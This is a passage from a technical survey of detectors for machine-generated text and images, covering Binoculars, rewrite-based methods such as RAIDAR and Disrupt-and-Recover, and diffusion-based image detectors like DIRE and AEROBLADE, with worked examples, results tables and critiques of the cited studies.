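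The expected surprise in the first row is 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.2 × 0.916. Over the two rows, observed surprise averages 0.714 and expected surprise averages 1.147, so the score is 0.62. If the sentence ended in "law", the observed average would rise to 1.263 while the expected average stayed the same, and the score would be 1.10. A list of page numbers with an observed surprise of only 0.1 would score 1 if its expected surprise were also 0.1.

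In the real capybara passage, a surprise of 2.20 and a score of 0.73 imply an expected surprise of about 3.0. Once the odd subject has appeared, both models spread their predictions over more words, which raises the score's denominator. The correction is incomplete because the denominator doesn't account for how surprising the first "capybara" is.

### Why the models should be close relatives

Suppose the writer picks tokens from a distribution r. In the notation of the previous section, the average observed surprise at each position is H(r) + KL(r‖q), and the expected surprise is H(p) + KL(p‖q). These are equal when r = p, so the argument about Fast-DetectGPT also applies here. The expected score is 1 rather than 0, both for pure samples from the base model and for human writing that that model predicts accurately. Hans and colleagues report a human mean of around 1. A tuned model's output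 is less varied and scores lower, so Binoculars can catch text from an unrelated chatbot if tuning has pushed that chatbot towards similar choices.

With two unrelated models, KL(p‖q) would be large and would vary from one context to the next. The denominator would then reflect how much the models disagree, and human text could score well below 1. Hans and colleagues require the two models to resemble each other more than either resembles a human writer.

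When Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B in both roles, the results were competitive but slightly worse than with two different models. They then fine-tuned one copy on example instructions and tested it after 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps. Detection improved almost steadily with more tuning, and the fully tuned Falcon-7B-Instruct did best. They suggest that the method transfers between models because most models share an architecture and much of their training data, but this experiment suggests that tuning matters too.

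### A ratio instead of a difference

Like Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT adjusts observed surprise for expected surprise, but it subtracts the expected surprise instead of dividing by it. It can use two models, one to supply the alternatives and one to score them. The expected surprise is then the same quantity as the Binoculars denominator.

Dividing observed surprise by expected surprise, instead of subtracting, gives more weight to small gaps in predictable text. The US Constitution had an observed surprise of 0.67 and an expected surprise of 0.88, a gap of 0.21. A passage from the *Cosmos* series had 2.39 and 2.83, a gap of 0.44. *Cosmos* looks more machine-like by difference, but the Constitution does by ratio, with 0.76 against 0.85 for *Cosmos*. Fast-DetectGPT's standard deviation also tends to shrink in predictable text, so the two detectors may disagree less often than this comparison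 suggests.

Fast-DetectGPT's expected score grows with the length of a machine-generated text, but the Binoculars ratio does not, because it is made of averages. Longer texts still help detection with Binoculars because they make those averages less noisy.

### The results of 2024

Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The samples were news articles, stories and student essays from an earlier detection project, with equal numbers of human and ChatGPT texts. Neither half of the ratio did as well alone:

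| True positive rate at 0.01% false positives | News | Stories | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Observed surprise only | 65% | 86% | 78% |
| Expected surprise only | 4% | 56% | 25% |

The Binoculars paper also tests continuations of news articles and medical abstracts, which Llama 2 and Falcon models wrote from the first 50 tokens of each text. Of nine results for the standard pair in its appendix, seven were above 90%, but the other two were 73% and 23%. All nine had an AUROC above 0.997.

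Hans and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.901 to maximise accuracy over their reference datasets, so it does not guarantee a 0.01% false positive rate. At this threshold, Binoculars caught 92% of GPT-3 samples and 90% of GPT-4 samples from a large public collection of prompts and answers. Requests for an unusual style made little difference. Asking Llama 2 to write like a pirate, for example, raised the share of missed texts by only about 1%. But when the researchers collected 129 new answers from GPT-4 in March 2024, Binoculars missed 58% of them, so the 90% figure was already a poor guide to how well it detects GPT-4 text.

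*DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, confirms that strict limits on false alarms make detection worse. It reports that Binoculars' F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, dropped by 14.0% under such a limit.

### Famous texts, random tokens and unfamiliar languages

News reports in July 2023 described several detectors flagging the US Constitution as AI-generated, as *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) recounts. Binoculars makes the same mistake. Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts, and three fell on the machine side of the threshold. These are six of the 11:

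| Text | Observed surprise | Expected surprise | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

A model that has memorised a passage usually ranks the correct next token first. Because the models still give some probability to alternatives that never occur, the passage scores like text generated by always choosing the most probable token. A low score can therefore be a sign that a text was in the training data.

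Fame alone doesn't have this effect. The opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* scored close to an ordinary human text, and its high surprise suggests that Falcon had not memorised most of the chapter. The *Cosmos* passage is harder to explain, because its surprise was also fairly high. Hans and colleagues say that Binoculars confidently labels both Bob Dylan songs in the table as human, but "Blowin' in the Wind" scored only 0.016 above the threshold.

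The detector measures how likely a similar language model would be to produce a text, and "Spotting LLMs with Binoculars" considers the Constitution's score consistent with that. Humans wrote the Constitution, but a model could easily recite it. The paper notes that flagging such text might be acceptable in a search for plagiarism but harmful when filtering a training corpus.

The opposite error occurs with text that no model would be likely to write, so a high score does not prove that a human wrote the text. Random sequences of tokens scored about 1.35 on average, further into the human range than human writing, because their observed surprise is very high while the expected surprise depends only on what the models predict.

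Binoculars has a similar problem with languages that Falcon handles poorly. Hans and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT text in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic. It missed much of the text in each language but rarely produced false positives. Hans and colleagues expect a pair of models with better multilingual training to catch more, which is plausible because a model can predict fluent Urdu only if it has learned Urdu.

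### Writers using a second language

Language learners often use common words and simple constructions, which could make their writing predictable enough to look machine-made. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, taken from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-generated, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

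Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the rate fell to 12%. Simplifying the American essays' vocabulary raised their rate to 57%. This is good evidence that vocabulary affected the scores, though the rewritten essays were no longer purely human. The samples were small, most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as first language.

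Liang and colleagues did not include Binoculars among the seven detectors they tested. Hans and colleagues ran it on essays from a web forum for English learners, and it correctly labelled 99.67% of them as human. It did equally well on grammar-corrected versions. Its false positive rate of 0.33% is far below the rates Liang and colleagues found, but 33 times the 0.01% in the headline result. Comparing the original and corrected essays does not test the effect of limited vocabulary, to which Liang and colleagues attributed the bias, because correcting grammar changes errors. There was also no matching set of essays by native speakers.

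Later tests are less reassuring. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 detectors on student essays. According to a summary by their employer, the security company Pindrop, most detectors flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers' essays, but the effect was usually small and varied by detector.

The largest study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after revision by a professional native-speaking editor. Among documents from before ChatGPT's release, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. Both rates depend on a lenient rule that flags any score above zero, which is roughly where scores for human text centre. The increase is more informative because the author and content stayed the same.

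Park and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0.0% for Binoculars, but this is probably an error. Their conversion treats ratios above 1 as machine-made, the reverse of the original rule. Their average converted score of 0.384 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.91, almost exactly at the original threshold. If they used the Falcon pair, the original rule might have flagged a large share of these human manuscripts.

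More native-sounding vocabulary lowered the false positive rate in one study, but professional editing raised it in another. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) offers an explanation. A limited vocabulary makes text less surprising, while grammatical errors make it more surprising, so an editor who removes errors can make a text look more machine-like.

The balance depends on the language. Using a small Llama model, Al Ali and colleagues found an average surprise of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, reproducing the original gap. In Czech, where complex word endings give learners more chances to make mistakes, non-native essays scored higher, averaging 3.48 against 3.19 for native ones. Three Czech detectors, none based on a likelihood score, showed no consistent bias against non-native writers. But one of them, a commercial product,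 flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its output barely correlated with surprise, so low perplexity does not seem to explain that difference.

Some of the gap between groups may come from how people write rather than who they are. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, criticises earlier work because it looked for unfairness only in attributes of the writer. Standardised tests make it easier to separate these influences because everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, argues that testing organisations can measure false positives more reliably for this reason, and cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not disadvantage non-native writers. That evidence supports detectors built for a particular test, but it is little help in judging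 the use of Binoculars on coursework.

### The implicit reward model detector

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, use the same kind of pair as Binoculars but compare the two models on the actual tokens only. The score is

r(x) = Σ log [q(x_i) / p(x_i)],

where q is again the tuned model and p the base model. A higher score means more machine-like. In the invented capybara sentence, "studied" contributes log(0.4/0.2) and "stars" log(0.6/0.4), for a total of 1.10. Ending in "law" would reduce the total to 0.29. A strange word is improbable under both models, so its strangeness largely cancels, even at its first appearance.

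The name comes from the theory of preference training. A reward model gives an answer a number for how well it matches human preferences. At the optimum, training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales, with β again the penalty for moving away from the base model. Rearranging gives

reward = β log(q/p) + a constant that depends on the prompt.

Liu and colleagues leave the prompt empty, which makes the constant the same for every text. Neither the constant nor β then affects the ranking, so they can ignore both. Real instruction tuning also includes steps other than preference training, so it is best to treat the reward as an interpretation. A simpler justification for the formula is that a likelihood ratio is the standard statistic for deciding which of two models wrote a text. The detector works to the extent that the base model stands in for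 human writers and the tuned model for chatbots in general.

Liu and colleagues tested it on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from four models of 2023: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. The figures are averages of AUROC and F1 over all the benchmark's tasks, in percent:

| Model pair | Implicit reward | Binoculars | Log-likelihood under the tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 87.7 | 77.5 |
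| Gemma-2-2B | 77.1 | 77.8 | 72.5 |

The choice of pair mattered more than the choice between the two detectors. Larger or newer models did not reliably improve detection. For example, the implicit reward detector averaged 82.6 with Qwen2-1.5B but 69.7 with its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Liu and colleagues graded by AUROC and F1, so it is unclear how many texts the detector would catch at a very low false positive rate.

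The score is a sum over tokens, so the best threshold changes roughly linearly with text length. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold on texts of one length and applied it to texts of other lengths, the Gemma pair's F1 fell to about 60, compared with about 72 for Binoculars. The detector was also weaker on human text that a language model had polished, with an AUROC of 0.85 even with the Llama pair. DetectRL counts such text as human, although some of its wording came from a machine.

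## Disrupt-and-Recover: asking a model to restore or rewrite the text

The zero-shot detectors described so far all use probabilities from a scoring model, whereas Disrupt-and-Recover needs only the text a model generates. It builds on two earlier methods, DNA-GPT and RAIDAR, which also compare a passage with new text from a model.

### Regenerating the ending and counting the edits

*DNA-GPT* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cuts a passage in the middle, gives the first half to a language model and has it write new endings. The detector then counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the new endings share with the original ending. Many shared n-grams suggest that the model wrote the passage.

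This design is weak because the first half of a text rarely determines the second, even when the same model wrote both. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* reports poor results for DNA-GPT except at low temperatures or small top-p values, where a model gives nearly the same continuation every time.

RAIDAR, a detector from Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), instead gives GPT-3.5 the whole passage to polish, refine or condense, and measures how much of the text changes. In one example, GPT-3.5 stripped the slang from a customer's burger review but made fewer changes to a machine-written version of the same review. Mao and colleagues suggest that machine text is already predictable to a similar model, so the model tends to change little of it when rewriting.

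RAIDAR's main measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

If 30 edits turn a 100-character review into its 90-character rewrite, the similarity is 0.70. A variant compares several rewrites with each other, because rewrites of machine text tend to vary less. Another has the model reverse the text's meaning, rewrite the result and reverse the meaning again, then checks whether the outcome matches a direct rewrite. A small classifier trained on labelled texts uses these measurements to predict whether a text is machine-generated.

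When the training and test texts were of the same kind, RAIDAR had an F1 score of 95 for code, 88 for Yelp reviews and 82 for research abstracts, but only 60 to 65 for news, creative writing and student essays. Flagging every text as machine-made gives an F1 of 67 if half the test set is machine-made, so the lower scores are weak, although they were higher than the other detectors' scores in the comparison.

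The classifier's accuracy also depends on which models and prompts produced the machine text in its training set. For abstracts by GPT-3.5, F1 fell from 82 to 49 when the training examples came from other models. When Mao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for code that a later rewrite would change heavily, F1 fell from 95 to 26. Training on output from two other prompts, one of them also written to evade detection, raised it to 89.

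### Shuffle, restore, compare

In *D&R*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the request to polish a text, which has no right answer, with a task that has one. Disrupt-and-Recover splits a text at its punctuation marks and randomly reorders the words within each chunk, keeping the chunks in sequence. It then uses a single prompt to have a model, usually DeepSeek-V3, restore the word order without adding or removing words.

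Suppose a person wrote "The old dog ate my violin quietly, then slept." The comma splits the sentence into two chunks, and shuffling the words within each chunk might give "violin old quietly The ate dog my, slept then." The model might then restore this as "The old dog quietly ate my violin, then slept."

| | The | old | dog | ate | my | violin | quietly | then | slept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
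| Original position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Restored position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Two of the detector's three scores compare word order. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of words. Nine words make 36 pairs, and three of these are now reversed, because "quietly" comes before "ate", "my" and "violin". The score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, or (33 − 3)/36 = 0.83. Spearman's ρ depends on how far each word moved. "Quietly" moved three places and three other words moved one place, so the squared moves add up to 12, and

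ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 0.90.

The remaining score, BERTScore, compares meaning. BERT, an older Google model, turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. For each token in either text, the program finds the most similar token in the other and records their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The average over the restored text's tokens is the precision P, the average over the original's tokens is the recall R, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). Both versions of the violin sentence contain the same words, but "quietly" appears next to different ones, so the score would be slightly below 1. A classifier trained on labelled texts then uses the three scores to predict whether a machine wrote the original.

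Suppose a machine wrote "The old dog quietly ate my violin, then slept." Shuffling it can produce the same scrambled sentence as before, so the recovery model would give the same range of answers. This time the likely answer matches the original exactly, and τ and ρ are both 1. The word-order scores therefore measure whether the writer chose the order that the recovery model would choose, and a person who chose that order would also score 1.

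Longer texts repeat words, so the program needs a rule for which "the" in one version corresponds to which in the other. Sun and colleagues suggest using the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Taken literally, this would give every text a τ and ρ of 1, because such a list contains no reversed pairs. But their published scores vary, so their program presumably matches words in some other way.

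Punctuation also affects how hard the text is to restore. In Sun and colleagues' example, the first human sentence has 23 words and no internal comma. The machine version opens with "In this study," which splits it into chunks of 3 and 19 words. The human sentence therefore has about 35,000 times as many possible orders (23! compared with 3! × 19!). The model restored the machine passage almost perfectly (τ = 0.99) and the human passage less accurately (τ = 0.76). None of the paper's tests holds chunk length constant, so it is unclear how much of such a gap comes from commas.

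Detection depends on how hard the disrupted text is to restore. When Sun and colleagues shuffled all the words of a text together, AUROC was only 0.56, which they attribute to the model failing to restore either human-written or model-generated text. Shuffling only the order of the chunks gave 0.74, because the model could restore both kinds well. Shuffling within chunks gave 0.96.

### The concentration assumption

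Sun and colleagues base the method on what they call the concentration assumption. This is the assumption that if a model restored the same shuffled text many times, its restorations would cluster closely around a machine-written original and scatter more widely around a human-written one. The method uses only one restoration, so it estimates how tightly they would cluster from that restoration's similarity to the original.

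Their first theorem justifies this step. Suppose the answer lies within a distance r of the original with probability at least 1 − δ, and that any answer this close has a similarity S of at least 1 − ω(r), where ω(r) is the most similarity that a change of size r can cost. Since S is never below zero, its average satisfies

E[S] ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − ω(r)).

With δ = 0.1 and ω(r) = 0.05, for example, the average similarity is at least 0.855.

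The second theorem concludes that machine text has a higher average similarity than human text, by at least some margin ε. The first theorem can't establish this alone because it gives only minimum values. Human text could have a lower guaranteed minimum and still have a higher average. Sun and colleagues therefore add further assumptions. If B is the guaranteed minimum for human text, these amount to

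E[S] for machine text ≥ B + 2ε

E[S] for human text < B + ε.

Subtracting one line from the other gives the theorem. The premises already contain the gap stated in the conclusion, so the proof is not evidence that machine text is easier to restore.

The upper limit on human similarity is the hardest premise to defend. Sun and colleagues argue that failed recoveries have a similarity near zero. BERTScore is unlikely to be that low, because even a badly ordered recovery contains mostly the same words as the original.

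The assumption has some empirical support. In a test on 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-generated research abstracts, the machine-generated ones averaged higher on all three scores. Sun and colleagues also raised the recovery model's temperature from 0.2 to 0.8, and similarity fell. This confirms that the scores drop when a model's answers vary more, but it doesn't show that human authorship causes the variation.

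### Results on six source models

For each dataset, Sun and colleagues took 1,000 human texts and had six models paraphrase them: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Qwen-Turbo, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The four main datasets contain research abstracts, news articles, film reviews and short stories. These are the average AUROCs over the six source models:

| Detector | Abstracts | News | Film reviews | Stories | Mean |
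| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt-and-Recover | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| RAIDAR | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DNA-GPT | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Binoculars | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The older methods did much worse on newer models, which their averages don't show. DNA-GPT had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.92 on GPT-2 text but only 0.46 to 0.53 on GPT-4.1 text. Disrupt-and-Recover did as well on the four newer models as on all six together. The appendix appears to contain copying errors, including identical news results for two of the other trained detectors, so small differences among the baselines mean little.

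Disrupt-and-Recover is also cheaper than RAIDAR because it calls the model once instead of about five times. Sun and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.20 per 1,000 texts, compared with $5 for RAIDAR, and an average wait of 2 seconds instead of 15.

On three datasets of shorter texts (how-to guides, news summaries and Reddit posts), Disrupt-and-Recover averaged 0.87, compared with 0.72 for RAIDAR and 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT. Its score here depended heavily on the source model, averaging 0.98 on text from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo but 0.81 on text from the four newer models. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are base models that were not trained to follow instructions, so their paraphrases may be easy to recognise for unrelated reasons.

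In the mismatch test, Disrupt-and-Recover had a mean AUROC of 0.979 when DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and restored the machine texts, and 0.960 when DeepSeek-V3 restored texts by the six other models, a drop of 1.9%. RAIDAR fell by 9.4%, from 0.971 to 0.879. The recovery model evidently doesn't have to be the source model. But the paper doesn't specify whether the classifier had trained on text from the same source models, so the test may not show how the detector handles an unfamiliar source model. This matters because RAIDAR's trouble with unfamiliar generators arose in its trained classifier.

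Sun and colleagues also tried Mistral-7B, which is small enough to run locally, as the recovery model. The mean AUROC over the four newer source models fell from 0.961 to 0.936. The drop was largest for research abstracts, from 0.91 to 0.85.

### What the classifier adds

Sun and colleagues describe Disrupt-and-Recover as zero-shot, but its last step is a classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts, which makes it a supervised detector with only three inputs. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use no labels, which may partly explain why they score lower. Training can't be the whole explanation, because several trained detectors in the comparison averaged only 0.78 to 0.84.

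An experiment that removed some of the inputs suggests the classifier does more than check for high similarity. On the four newer source models, BERTScore alone had an AUROC of 0.77, the two word-order scores together had 0.69, and all three inputs had 0.96. If BERTScore and the word-order scores were independent and normally distributed, the best combination would reach only about 0.81, so the classifier must be using some relationship between the scores, such as a BERTScore that is unusually high for a given amount of reordering.

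The concentration assumption predicts that machine text will have higher similarity, but similarity of meaning alone detects machine text less well than RAIDAR, which had an AUROC of 0.88 on the same texts. Most of Disrupt-and-Recover's advantage comes from a learned pattern that the theorems don't describe, which weakens the link between the theory and the result.

### Paraphrases, text lengths and false alarms

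The machine texts in these experiments are paraphrases of the human ones. Both versions cover the same subject, so the detector can't succeed by recognising topics, but the content of every machine text came from a person. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for reproducing published detection experiments, found that machine-rewritten human text was the hardest kind to detect and fully generated text the easiest. That difficulty probably explains much of Binoculars' poor result, since its AUROC was above 0.99 on the generated text in its own paper.

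Paraphrasing may also help methods that compare a text with a model's rewrite of it. A model has already rewritten the paraphrased text once, so there is less to change in a second rewrite. The same should be true of a human draft edited with an AI tool. For a detector like RAIDAR, high similarity between a text and its rewrite may therefore show only that a model edited the text at some point.

Sun and colleagues classify the four main datasets as texts longer than 800 words. This can't be right for the five-sentence stories, which would have to average more than 160 words per sentence, and research abstracts are rarely that long. The unit may be characters, although even 800 characters seems long for the stories. The 0.96 figure therefore isn't evidence about long documents. Length also doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, since the five-sentence stories gave the best result.

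The paper also gives true positive rates for the four newer source models:

| | Main datasets | Short texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 1% false positives | 75 to 91% | 48 to 58% |
| At 5% false positives | 85 to 95% | 65 to 74% |

There are no matching figures for RAIDAR or the other baselines. With 1,000 human texts per dataset, a 1% false positive rate means at most ten misclassified texts, and fewer if some of the 1,000 were used for training.

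The true positive rates for short texts also don't fit the reported AUROCs. For GPT-4.1, the detector caught 57.6% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate and 73.6% at 5%. Even if it ranked all the remaining texts at random, its AUROC would be about 0.85, yet the reported values average 0.82. The two sets of figures may come from different samples, but the true positive rates need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

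### A geometric account of rewriting

In *Learn-to-Distance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why rewriting changes human text more than model text. They treat each text as a point in space and assume that everything a given model can write lies on a flat surface. Human texts can lie off this surface. Rewriting moves a text to the nearest point on the surface, then takes a small random step along it.

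Suppose a human text lies 3 units above the surface. Rewriting drops it to the point directly below and then moves it 4 units sideways, so by Pythagoras's theorem the rewrite is 5 units from the original. A machine text already lies on the surface, so if it also moves 4 units sideways, its rewrite is 4 units away. In this picture, the average distance between a text and its rewrite is at least as large for human text as for machine text, and the two averages are equal only if all human text lies on the surface too.

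The same picture suggests why rewriting might still work when the detector doesn't know the prompt. A different prompt moves the machine's text along the surface but not off it. Zhou and colleagues show that the average gap between human and machine distances is at least the average height of human text above the surface, minus an amount that depends on the size of that sideways move.

As with the concentration assumption, the main result follows closely from the setup, which assumes that machine text lies on the surface and that rewriting ends there. The guarantee for unknown prompts also requires that rewriting move text only a short distance along the surface. RAIDAR's evasive prompts show how this requirement can fail, since they ask for machine text that a rewrite will change a great deal.

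Zhou and colleagues also prove a version with weaker assumptions, in which human and machine text each lie on a curved surface. They cite measurements suggesting that human text varies in about 8.5 to 10 independent directions and machine text in only 6 to 8. A surface with fewer dimensions takes up little of a larger space, as a sheet of paper does in a room, so few human texts should lie very close to the machine-text surface. If "close" means within a tenth of the maximum distance and machine text has two fewer dimensions than human text, the share of human texts that are close is on the order of 0.1², or 1%, times an unknown constant.

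### Learning the distance

Edit counts and BERTScore are fixed ways to measure the distance between a text and its rewrite. Zhou and colleagues train a language model to supply a better one. Their distance between texts X and Y is

d(X, Y) = | log p(X) / length of X − log p(Y) / length of Y |,

where p is the trained model's probability and length is counted in tokens. If the original has an average log-likelihood of −2.6 per token and the rewrite −2.1, the distance is 0.5. Training adjusts the model so that this distance becomes large for human texts and small for machine texts. The detector averages the distance over several rewrites.

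The distance doesn't measure how much the model changed the text, because two texts with entirely different wording have a distance of zero if their average log-likelihoods are equal. Computing it requires probabilities from the detector's own model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, but not from the source model.

In the main test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote, polished or expanded human texts from three datasets. Across the 27 combinations of model, revision type and dataset, the learned distance had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for RAIDAR and 0.68 for Binoculars. RAIDAR scored almost exactly the same in Sun and colleagues' experiments, and Binoculars performed poorly on machine-revised text in both studies.

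Training seems to account for most of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues used the same formula with an untrained model, it performed far worse. On average, training closed more than 90% of the gap to a perfect AUROC. Imitate Before Detect, which fine-tunes a scoring model on machine style and does no rewriting, averaged 0.95 in the same 27 tests, well above RAIDAR, which rewrites the text but uses a simpler classifier.

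Zhou and colleagues say the ideal distance should be zero when both texts are machine-made and as large as possible when only one is. Since the rewrite is always machine-made, this distance would show only whether a human wrote the original. Learning the distance is then close to training an ordinary classifier, with the rewrite serving mainly as a reference for comparison.

### Perplexity across rewrites and after shuffling

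*Variation is the Key* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VaryBalance, which also uses rewrites to adjust a measure of surprise. It asks a model for several revisions of a text, and a small scoring model computes the log perplexity of the original and of each revision. VaryBalance then averages the squared differences in log perplexity between the revisions and the original. In a preliminary sample of 400 pairs, this average was about 0.34 for human texts and 0.009 for machine texts.

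The final score is in effect the original's log perplexity multiplied by e^m, where m is the average squared difference between the log perplexities of the original and its revisions. If the original is less surprising than its revisions, m is made negative. A high score indicates human writing. For example, if a human text has a log perplexity of 3.0 and its two revisions have 2.4 and 2.5, m is 0.305 and the score rises to 4.1. If a machine text has a log perplexity of 2.0 and both its revisions have 2.1, m is only -0.01, so the score barely changes.

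Ordinary perplexity does much of the work. With the same scoring model, Li and colleagues compared AUROCs with and without the adjustment:

| Text | Log perplexity alone | VaryBalance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student essays | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Reddit posts | 0.942 | 0.969 |
| Machine-rewritten text | 0.812 | 0.910 |

Rewriting added nothing where perplexity-based detection was already nearly perfect, and it helped most with text that a machine had rewritten. On rewritten text from three models, VaryBalance had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.91, while Binoculars ranged from 0.59 to 0.82.

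*Luminol-AIDetect* shuffles the text, as Disrupt-and-Recover does, but doesn't use a model to restore it. It usually reorders whole sentences within each paragraph, and reorders words only when a text has a single sentence. It then uses GPT-Neo to measure perplexity before and after shuffling. If perplexity rises from 10 to 14, the difference is 4 and the ratio is 1.4. Shuffling typically raises the perplexity of machine text more, perhaps because its original order was closer to what a language model would predict. The detector combines five such measures by majority vote, using probability curves fitted in advance to human and machine texts from the same subject area. Like Disrupt-and-Recover, it is described as zero-shot but needs labelled examples.

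The main test of Luminol-AIDetect used *RAID* (2024), a benchmark with text from 11 models in eight subject areas. Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%, so Luminol-AIDetect was better only at avoiding false alarms. Luminol-AIDetect missed 15% of machine-written research abstracts.

Binoculars had low error rates here but performed near chance on paraphrased news and stories. Disrupt-and-Recover did better on paraphrases, with an AUROC of 0.96, than on unaltered RAID texts, where it scored 0.87. The two papers may have used different samples from RAID, but which detector is better seems to depend on whether a machine composed the text or reworded something a person had written.

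## DIRE and AEROBLADE: reconstructing images

Reconstruction error is easier to measure in images than in text. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can subtract one image from another. If a pixel with a brightness of 120 is reconstructed as 123, the error is 3. Words like "dog" and "hound" can't be subtracted, so text detectors need probabilities or a similarity score like the ones in Disrupt-and-Recover.

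The main image detectors use parts of diffusion models. To train such a model, a program mixes an image x with random noise ε,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

and a network learns to predict ε from the mixture. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the step t increases. At a = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step.

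Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, save computation by working on a compressed version of the image called a latent. They rely on an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a latent with one forty-eighth as many numbers, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. According to *Déjà VAE* (2026), most images from today's generators come out of such a decoder.

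### DIRE: to noise and back

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, use a diffusion model in both directions. DDIM, a way of running the model without fresh randomness, makes it possible to work back from an image to the noise that would have produced it. DIRE does this in 20 steps, regenerates the image from that noise, and records the difference:

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|.

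I stands for the inversion to noise and R for the regeneration. The result is an error image with a value for every pixel. A standard image classifier then learns to tell the error images of photographs from those of generated pictures.

The regenerated image is always something the diffusion model can produce. A generated image already fits that description, so regeneration should leave it nearly unchanged. A photograph comes from a different distribution, and regeneration moves it towards the model's. Zhou and colleagues use the same reasoning in their geometric account of rewriting text.

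Wang and colleagues reconstructed images with ADM, an early diffusion model trained on bedroom pictures. They reported that a classifier trained on real bedroom pictures and ones generated by ADM averaged 99.9% accuracy on images from eight diffusion models, and that neither blur nor JPEG compression reduced its performance. Training on images from StyleGAN, which is not a diffusion model, still gave 97.9%, although the theory gives no reason to expect this.

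### What the DIRE classifiers had learned

In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) ran the published DIRE code and classifiers on their own images. The classifiers labelled almost everything as generated, including the photographs. At a 5% false positive rate, they detected none of the generated images.

The cause was a file format. The photographs in Wang and colleagues' data were JPEG files, a format that discards some detail, and the code gave each error image the same format as its source. The error images of photographs were therefore JPEGs, while those of generated pictures were PNGs, which lose nothing. Ricker and colleagues tested the effect by changing only the formats:

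| Error images labelled "real" | Error images labelled "generated" | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From photographs, JPEG | From ADM images, PNG | 99.6 to 100% |
| From photographs, JPEG | From ADM images, JPEG | 50% |
| From ADM images, PNG | From other ADM images, PNG | 50% |
| From ADM images, JPEG | From other ADM images, PNG | 99.7 to 99.9% |

The last two rows contain no photographs, yet the classifiers "detected" the generated images almost perfectly once half the files were JPEGs, because they had learned to recognise compression.

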